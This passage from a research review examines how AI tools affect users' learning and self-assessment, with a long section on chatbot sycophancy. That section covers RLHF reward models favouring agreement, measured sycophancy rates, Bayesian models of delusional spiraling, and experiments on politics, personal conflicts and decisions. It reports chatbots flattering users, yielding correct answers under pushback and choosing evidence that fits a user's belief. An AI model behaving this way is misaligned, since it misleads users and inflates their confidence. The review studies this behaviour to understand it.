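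In the Copilot trial, users underestimated the benefit. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, had programmers build a basic web server and measured a productivity gain of 55.8% among those with the tool. Those programmers estimated the gain at 35% on average, as did the comparison group, who had only watched a tutorial about Copilot. This suggests that the users based their estimates more on a general opinion of such tools than on their experience in the trial. Such an opinion will be too low when a tool suits the task unusually well, as it did here, and too high when it suits the task badly, as in METR's 2025 trial.

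### Skill after the AI is gone

An AI can also raise the quality of someone's work without teaching them to do it. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, tested this with consultants at the firm BCG, most of whom could not program. The trial involved 986 consultants, but the paper gives a sample size of 573, and 487 people submitted work. One group spent 20 minutes learning to use ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 at the time, and the other spent 20 minutes learning to use public resources such as the programming forum Stack Overflow. Everyone then had 90 minutes for each of two data-science tasks, which the researchers had designed so that ChatGPT could help with them but not solve them alone.

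The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher than the other group on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. Those who already had some coding skill did as well as BCG's data scientists on the coding and statistics tasks. Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the researchers found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better. Two tasks are not much practice, so people might still learn over a longer period. But a manager would have been wrong to conclude from the finished work alone that the consultants had acquired the skill.

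Wiles and colleagues also asked the consultants which problems ChatGPT could solve. After the experiment, the group that had worked with it successfully for hours guessed worse than the group that had not used it, and was more overconfident about what it could do. This finding concerns the consultants' beliefs about the AI and does not show whether they overrated their own skill.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%, but when the students later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions largely prevented this loss.

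A student who looked only at the practice grades would have had good reason to think the work was going well. Psychologists have long known that performance during practice is a poor guide to learning, because conditions that help people get answers right while practicing can make them remember less. It is less clear whether AI makes students misjudge their learning, since Maier and colleagues detected no such effect in their fractions experiment.

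Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that 10 to 15 minutes of working with AI could worsen people's later performance without it. Across three experiments with 1,222 people, some participants practised with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. In the first experiment, they worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5, which already had each solution, and then did three more alone. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who had worked without AI throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem was a sign of giving up.

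Part of that difference may come from how the researchers selected their sample. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, since the AI could supply the answers, so weaker participants stayed in the AI group. Experiment 2 instead screened people with a short test before any of them saw the AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was not.

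Performance depended more on how people used the assistant than on whether they had it. The 61% of users who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The groups had similar scores on the opening test, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task from the start. For both experiments, Liu and colleagues report the problems people solved and skipped but no confidence ratings, so the results show that performance fell but not whether people noticed.

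Programmers can also learn less when they use AI. Riva and colleagues describe a randomised study of 52 developers who were learning a new programming library. Those with AI help averaged about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or requested explanations tended to learn more, although they had chosen this approach rather than being assigned it.

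Under other conditions, people keep some of what they gain. In a trial reviewed by Riva and colleagues, 194 physics undergraduates learned more in less time from an AI tutor built around active learning than from a class based on the same principles. When another company gave 5,172 customer-support agents an AI assistant, they resolved 15% more issues per hour, and they kept part of that improvement when the assistant was down. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved the drafts of junior lawyers most. On a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no average gain.

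## How an agreeable chatbot can raise confidence without adding evidence

Someone who is unsure how good their work is can ask a chatbot to assess it. The assessment is useful only if the chatbot would have rated worse work lower. A sycophantic chatbot is less likely to do so, and in two mathematical models from 2026, sycophancy can make even a perfectly logical user more confident in a mistake.

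### Forms of sycophancy

A sycophantic chatbot may agree with a false claim, drop a correct answer when the user objects, or praise poor work. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers. Forty-four covered open agreement with factual errors, 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities or work, and only one covered subtler flattery of the user's competence, such as lowering the standard for feedback. The researchers also surveyed 106 experts, who mostly counted unwarranted praise as sycophancy but disagreed about whether softening feedback or avoiding criticism counted.

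A chatbot's agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only "inappropriate agreement". *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compares praise with the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability. Enthusiastic praise for solving a simple sum would suit a five-year-old but be excessive for an engineer. A chatbot can also praise an essay lavishly while disagreeing with its conclusion, so a test for one kind of sycophancy can miss the other.

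### How training can reward agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe an idealised version of that adjustment:

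new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing responses earn one point more than corrections. Training with β = 1 raises agreement to 40%, and training with β = 2 raises it to 65%. If corrections earned the extra point instead, training with β = 1 would cut agreement to 8%.

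Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Correction scored higher on average for most questions, but agreement scored higher for roughly 30–40%. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement scored higher and less common on the others.

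Human ratings show only a weak preference for agreement in the three collections Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined. In one, from crowdworkers, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In another, from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest when the user was right, but voters on the public site Chatbot Arena also favoured agreement with mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, by 23 percentage points.

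Developers also increasingly use AI models as judges, which can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small model trained on criteria emphasising such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the criteria emphasised the opposite. The effect was small, even though the researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce it.

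In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it because it was too sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI as later admitting that it had no deployment tests tracking sycophancy.

### How common it is

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has the best figures on sycophancy in real conversations. The company used an automated classifier on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. These conversations made up only about 6% of Claude's use, so the figures are weak evidence about users who ask for comments on a report. Another limitation is that a Claude model did the grading.

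Newer models seem to be less sycophantic. In a test built from conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic answers to relationship questions about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reports a marked improvement in Claude Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6.

Tests designed to provoke sycophancy give a much wider range. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement, and sycophancy rates across 14 models ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, models gave sycophantic replies to 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from users who seemed open to it. Adding a short user profile before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. Chatbots that remember their users may therefore be more sycophantic than tests without a profile suggest.

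Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate also depended heavily on the subject. For Sonnet 4.6, it was 41.9% when users offered moral reasoning and 0.3% when they answered chemistry questions. Praise seems much better calibrated when there is a correct answer to compare the work with.

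These rates can't be combined into one figure for how sycophantic a model is. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on one about personal advice. Small changes in wording also affect how often models agree. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about decisions such as naming a cat. The models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 27 percentage points more often than with the same sentence ending in "right?". In five of six model families, newer models had come to agree less often with "right?" than with a neutral question. But writing "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement by 24 points on average, including in the models whose agreement dropped most with "right?".

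### Examples chosen to fit a belief

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as a way of choosing evidence. In the model, a user sees some initial data, d0, and gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d0). The user then tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h\*, picked at random according to those probabilities, and the chatbot replies with a new example, d1. An honest chatbot draws d1 from the world, whatever the user said, while a sycophantic one draws it from the examples that would occur if h\* were true.

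Either way, the user assumes that the example came from the world and applies Bayes' rule:

p(h | d0, d1) = p(d1 | h) × p(h | d0) / Σ p(d1 | h′) × p(h′ | d0)

The sum in the denominator covers every hypothesis h′ the user is considering.

In the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Wason introduced in 1960, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Suppose 100 users try the task with a chatbot. The rule is "three even numbers", and the users consider only this rule and a narrower one, "even numbers rising by 2". Every example of the narrow rule rises by 2, as 8-10-12 does. Suppose, for simplicity, that one in four examples of the true rule does too. After seeing 2-4-6, each user thinks the narrow rule is 80% likely, so 80 of them name it to the chatbot and 20 name the true rule.

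If the source is sycophantic, all 80 users who named the narrow rule see another example that rises by 2. The other 20 see examples of the true rule, of which 5 rise by 2 and 15 do not. Anyone who sees a rise of 2 now gives the narrow rule a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25), or 94%. Anyone who sees something else, such as 2-8-14, knows that the narrow rule is wrong. The average belief in the narrow rule stays at 80%, with 85 users at 94% and 15 at zero. With an honest source, 75 of the 100 users would have seen a counterexample, and the average would have fallen to about 24%.

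Users' average belief in a hypothesis h stays the same whatever the numbers, because as a group they see the mix of examples their beliefs led them to expect. Across all users, the chance of seeing a particular example d1 is Σ p(d1 | h\*) × p(h\* | d0), which is also the denominator of Bayes' rule. The two cancel when the updated beliefs are averaged over users, leaving p(d1 | h) × p(h | d0) summed over every possible d1. This sum equals p(h | d0), the original belief.

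Each user still becomes more confident. Three examples in a row that rise by 2 raise a user's confidence in the narrow rule from 80% to 99.6%. An honest source would produce such a run only once in 64 tries. After many rounds with the sycophantic source, about 80 of the 100 users are almost certain of the wrong rule, and about 20 are almost certain of the right one. All of them reasoned correctly from the examples, and their only mistake was about where the examples came from.

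The result depends on users naming hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 users named the rule they thought most likely, they would all see a rise of 2, and the average belief in the wrong rule would reach 94%. Sycophancy could then move a group away from the truth.

### The 2-4-6 experiment with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using "all three numbers must be even" as the rule. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave each person three sequences, starting with 2-4-6. After each sequence, participants guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's instructions.

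| Chatbot | How it chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of even numbers, whatever the person guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Rule-disconfirming | To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | No instructions on sequences, but told to validate the person enthusiastically | 11.8% | – |
| Rule-confirming | To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
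| Default | No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

(The paper gives the agreeable group's change in confidence only on a chart.)

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). Their confidence also fell sharply, which was appropriate because the sequences exposed guesses that were too narrow. Confidence rose among people who used the default chatbot, although 94% of them had the wrong rule at the end.

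Some of the researchers' planned comparisons gave less clear results. The difference in discovery between confirming and disconfirming sequences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The default chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), but the 95% confidence interval just includes no difference. The disconfirming sequences may have been less helpful than intended. The paper's example, 2-8-14, rules out "increases by 2" but still rises in equal steps, which could suggest another rule that is too narrow.

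The evidence on confidence is stronger. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when they saw confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 points when they saw disconfirming ones.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaved much like the one told to confirm guesses. The two groups did not differ significantly in discovery (p = 0.69) or confidence (p = 0.16). The researchers also tested for equivalence, but their margin for discovery was 11.9 percentage points, about twice the default group's discovery rate. Even if the outcomes were the same, the default chatbot's responses may not have come from a tendency to please users. Given 2-4-6, a natural next example is 8-10-12, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may treat a user's guess as a request for examples that fit it.

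Dropout rates also differed between groups. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the rule-confirming group. People may have left because the sequences frustrated them, which would make the random group look more successful than it was. But if another 16% of that group had stayed and all failed, its discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

The agreeable chatbot can raise confidence through praise alone, and the rule-confirming one can do so just by giving examples that fit the user's rule. The experiment can't show whether the two affect discovery differently, because the discovery rates, 11.8% and 8.4%, are too close for groups of about 100 people. Ye and colleagues cite another experiment in which validating language mainly made a chatbot more enjoyable, while one-sided facts mainly made people's views more extreme.

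### Spiraling, and whether a warning helps

The 2-4-6 model assumes that the source invents nothing false and that the user never suspects the source. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) relax both assumptions in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They use "delusional spiraling" to mean long conversations that leave people dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

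Their simulated user starts out 50% sure of a true claim. In each round, the user states an opinion for or against it, chosen at random according to their current belief. The chatbot privately sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the claim, and reports one. With probability π it replies sycophantically, giving whatever report best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to make the report up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. The user updates by Bayes' rule, treating every report as impartial. Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so 12 more reports against the claim than for it make the user 99% sure that the claim is false, which the researchers call a catastrophic spiral.

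Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of sycophancy tested. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and occurred in half of conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one. Sycophancy does more damage because the chatbot answers an early doubt with reports that strengthen it, which makes the user more likely to express the doubt again.

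Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. If a user says a true claim is false, and the chatbot has two facts that each have a 40% chance of supporting the user's view, at least one will support it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). The chatbot can report that one, whereas an impartial chatbot would report a supporting fact only 40% of the time. With the agreeable chatbot, most of the evidence the user hears points the wrong way, even though all of it is true.

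In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, knowing about sycophancy only partly protected users. The simulated user understood exactly how the chatbot chose its reports but had to work out how often it was sycophantic. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, flattery was so frequent that the user soon noticed and discounted it. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot misled informed users more often than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

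The researchers regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist an agreeable chatbot. That limit applies only to people who learn about the subject solely from the chatbot, because the simulated user, unlike a real one, can't look things up, ask a friend or stop the conversation.

Logs of real delusional conversations are consistent with a feedback loop between user and chatbot. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical model in which each influenced the other fit the logs better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbot's messages ascribed grand significance to the user. Both studies looked at conversations that had already gone wrong, so they can't show how often such conversations occur.

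### When someone asks whether a draft is good

When a writer asks a chatbot about a draft, h\* is "this draft is good" and the examples are the chatbot's comments. An honest reviewer's comments would reflect the draft's mix of strengths and weaknesses. A sycophantic chatbot would give the comments that a good draft would get, perhaps five accurate remarks about structure and tone, and would not mention missing evidence. Like the truthful sycophant in the simulation, it would mislead only by what it leaves out. A writer who takes the five remarks as a fair sample will become more confident that the draft is good.

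General praise such as "this is excellent" works differently because it contains no detail to check. Its value as evidence depends on how often the chatbot praises bad drafts. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 50% chance that a draft is good, and the chatbot praises 90% of good drafts and 80% of bad ones. Praise should then raise the writer's confidence only to 53%. But if the writer believes the chatbot praises only 20% of bad drafts, the same praise will raise their confidence to 82%.

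None of these studies measured how often chatbots praise bad workplace drafts. But the quality of a memo or proposal is partly a matter of interpretation, like the moral reasoning that drew so much excessive praise in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests. Chatbots can also follow the user's view in professional work, as the AI did in Everett and colleagues' trial when it anchored on the physicians' diagnoses.

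The comparison with the number game has limits. Participants had only the chatbot's sequences as evidence, while a writer can reread the draft or show it to a colleague. Batista and Griffiths also note that their task was abstract and low-stakes, and that in creative work it is often right for a chatbot to follow the user's preferences.

If a writer instead says "I think this draft is weak", a chatbot that selects evidence to fit the user's opinion will list weaknesses, and the writer may end up underrating good work. A flattering chatbot will offer reassurance. Researchers could tell these two behaviors apart by submitting the same draft with a confident note, a doubtful note and no note, and comparing the comments.

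## Experiments on flattering chatbots and how users rate themselves

Since 2025, several teams have tested flattering chatbots on real people instead of simulated users. People who discussed politics or a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot ended up surer of themselves than people whose chatbot disagreed with them. But in an experiment covering 30 kinds of decision, an ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first inclination, even though most of its arguments supported that inclination. Very little research has tested flattery about people's own work.

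### Four political topics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o after the chatbot had been given no special instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

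*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group and lowered certainty. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had predicted one. All these changes are small, and they can't show that anyone's confidence was misplaced, because there is no correct answer to compare a political opinion with.

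The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is a form of overplacement, and the closest these experiments came to measuring an inflated view of one's own ability. However, the conversations were about politics, and the researchers did not compare the ratings with a test of intelligence or empathy, so the results do not show which people were overrating themselves.

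A sycophantic chatbot can offer one-sided facts, validation or both. To separate their effects, Rathje and colleagues ran a third experiment with 1,183 people, using GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some chatbots supported or challenged people's views with facts, and others did so without them. When the chatbots gave facts, people ended up with more extreme attitudes after talking to the sycophantic version than after the disagreeable one. When the chatbots gave no facts, the researchers found no such difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. These results fit Batista and Griffiths' account, in which evidence chosen to suit a belief raises confidence even in someone who reasons well.

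### Personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

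That figure appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. The models affirmed users 48% more than humans did on the advice requests, and they affirmed 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the harmful acts. These three figures average 49. Humans affirmed none of the Reddit posts, so no ratio can be calculated there. On the advice requests, humans affirmed 39% of the actions, so if this reading is right, the models affirmed about 87%. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice requests counted.

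Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

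| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source label varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Effect of sycophancy on willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In the live chats, people's sense of being right averaged about 5.2 out of 7 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 with the other, a difference of 1.04 points. Sycophancy also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault in their letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those given sycophantic advice, 50% did so, compared with 75% of the rest.

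The researchers detected no effect of tone on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, whether the replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Participants rated the same reply as better and more trustworthy when it was labelled as written by a person rather than an AI, but sycophantic replies swayed them about as much under either label.

These experiments compare endorsement with criticism, so they can't show how much the flattering replies raised people's confidence and how much the critical ones lowered it. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison group because participants often took neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear whether people in the live chats were wrong to feel surer, because nobody independently judged their conflicts, whereas the imagined disputes came with a verdict from Reddit users. Cheng and colleagues explain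 in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous situations, in which people might change their minds.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether people are better or worse off with a sycophantic chatbot than with none. In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, splitting savings between a safe account and a share fund, or estimating a tax bill. After reading each task, they said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or talk first to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and conversations lasted about three minutes.

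The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that the ordinary chatbot was, if anything, slightly more sycophantic than most.

To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers compared people who leaned towards a high choice, such as giving the stranger a lot, with people who leaned towards a low one. Without a chatbot, the two groups' final choices differed by an average of 1.03 standard deviations. If flattery strengthens people's inclinations, talking to a sycophantic chatbot should widen this gap. The table shows each chatbot's effect compared with deciding alone, in standard deviations except in the first row.

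| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments supporting the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap in confidence about which direction was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors (tasks with a correct answer) | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty (tasks with a correct answer) | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty (other tasks) | +0.13 | +0.20 |

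The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in choices by about a fifth, while the more sycophantic one left it almost unchanged. But of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% had predicted that sycophantic advice would widen the gap.

Conlon and Schwardmann explain this by saying that even a sycophantic chatbot tells people things they had overlooked. About four in ten of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, and people are more likely to have missed those than arguments on their own side. One participant, for example, was leaning towards counting the 1s in many tables of numbers for pay. The chatbot agreed that this would earn more, but warned that the work could become tedious and calculated that 20 tables would pay $5 for 20 to 40 minutes' work. The participant then committed to ten tables.

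After talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, people with opposite leanings were further apart in how sure they were of their own direction, but not in their choices. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people both more certain and more accurate, so at least some of the added certainty was justified. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by about as much, but the evidence that it improved accuracy is weaker. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and people, its effect on errors shrank to 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. On the other 23 tasks, it raised certainty significantly more than the ordinary chatbot did, but there is no way to check whether those decisions were better.

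### Why the results differ

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no conversation. An ordinary chatbot could leave people slightly less set in their views than no conversation would, but still much surer than a critical chatbot would. Rathje and colleagues had a control group, and in their first experiment GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. None of the three studies therefore shows that an ordinary chatbot entrenches people's views more than no advice would.

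The three teams also measured different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann's main result is about choices, while the other two teams asked people how certain or how right they felt. The results on confidence are more similar, since the more sycophantic chatbot in the 30-task experiment made people surer of their initial leaning.

The tasks probably matter as well. In most of the 30 tasks, the chatbot had a fair description of the problem and could add a calculation or an overlooked drawback. In a personal conflict, it has only one person's account, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective. People had formed their leanings on the 30 tasks only moments earlier, whereas people may hold a view on abortion or a grievance against a friend for years. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm when someone's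 identity or ego is involved. In their experiment, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap less on moral tasks than on others, but the difference could be due to chance, and sharing a few dollars with a stranger involves little ego.

Across these studies, selective content influenced users more than a pleasant manner did. One-sided facts made political attitudes more extreme, while a warm tone did not change how people judged their conflicts. In the 30-task experiment, the share of supporting arguments predicted a chatbot's effect on choices better than its agreement or flattery did. A chatbot that leaves out a draft's weaknesses may therefore mislead the writer more than one that calls the draft brilliant.

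### Which chatbots people prefer

Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots, which they regarded as unbiased, to disagreeable ones, which they regarded as highly biased. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return for similar advice. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between response styles. Most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

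However, people don't seem to want more flattery than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar pattern in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, in which 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers instructed the model to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or left it as it was. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, and the ordinary version 4.26 and 4.41. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

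The ordinary version was already quite agreeable. In a separate test, Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer to a factual question. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. People had therefore given higher trust ratings to a less reliable chatbot. They may have been reacting to its tone, though, since the instructions changed that as well as how readily it agreed. The policy discussions also gave them no chance to see how it handled facts.

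People's confidence in their opinions fell after 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% of those with the ordinary version. This difference is uncertain, because the test across all four versions fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions.

### Praise for people's own work

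Chatbots do change their comments on a piece of work to suit the user's opinion of it. Naveed and Fain asked the same four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to comment on arguments, mathematical work and poems. They submitted each piece with and without a note that gave the user's opinion of it or said who wrote it. They then used GPT-4o to judge which comments were more positive. The table leaves out ties, so 50% would mean the note made no difference.

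| Note from the user | Objective version: more positive with the note | Ordinary version: more positive with the note |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 65.2% | 94.7% |
| "I wrote" it | 64.4% | 79.5% |
| "I really dislike" it | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| "I did not write" it | 48.0% | 45.6% |

A writer who doubts a draft is therefore more likely to get harsher comments than to be reassured, while a confident writer gets kinder ones. Even the version instructed to be objective favoured work that the user liked or had written. But these tests involved no people, so they don't show whether writers believe the comments.

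Naveed and Fain also had 198 people use the chatbots to improve their own writing. Each participant wrote two emails without help, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They then got at least two rounds of comments from one of the four chatbot versions and revised the emails themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version had commented on them or whether a draft was first or last.

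| Version | Average gain in score | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.34 | 14.7 |
| Ordinary | 0.29 | 8.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 0.32 | 6.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 0.24 | 8.8 |

The final emails did not differ significantly in quality, but the study could have missed a meaningful difference. The 95% confidence intervals for the differences from the ordinary version run from about −0.13 to 0.20 points, which is wide compared with an average gain of 0.30. No group revised without AI, so some of the gain may have come from rereading the email. The emails were also short and easy, and a flattering chatbot might do more harm on a long report with a serious flaw. Most importantly for the question of overconfidence, Naveed and Fain compared the scores and revisions but not how good participants thought their emails were.

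*Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) reports an experiment that added an AI-written positive summary to critical feedback on people's own cover letters. Participants rated how capable they felt of writing such a letter before and after the feedback, and the researchers used a rubric to score the revisions. These ratings measured confidence in a skill, not opinions of a particular letter, and the AI summarized real criticism positively rather than giving unearned praise. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help on a technical task could stop novices from correcting their misconceptions. This suggests that sycophancy can harm people's work, but not that it makes them overrate it.

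No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned AI praise for people's own essays, code or plans and then compared their ratings of the work with independent ones. The claim that flattering chatbots make people overrate their work is mostly an inference from experiments on politics and personal conflicts. The inference is plausible because chatbots give kinder comments on work the user likes, and selective evidence can raise confidence. But work differs from a political opinion because colleagues, tests or clients may soon expose its faults. People may also discount praise from a chatbot they know to be flattering, although the participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment who named flattery as a drawback of AI responded to the chatbot much as the others did.

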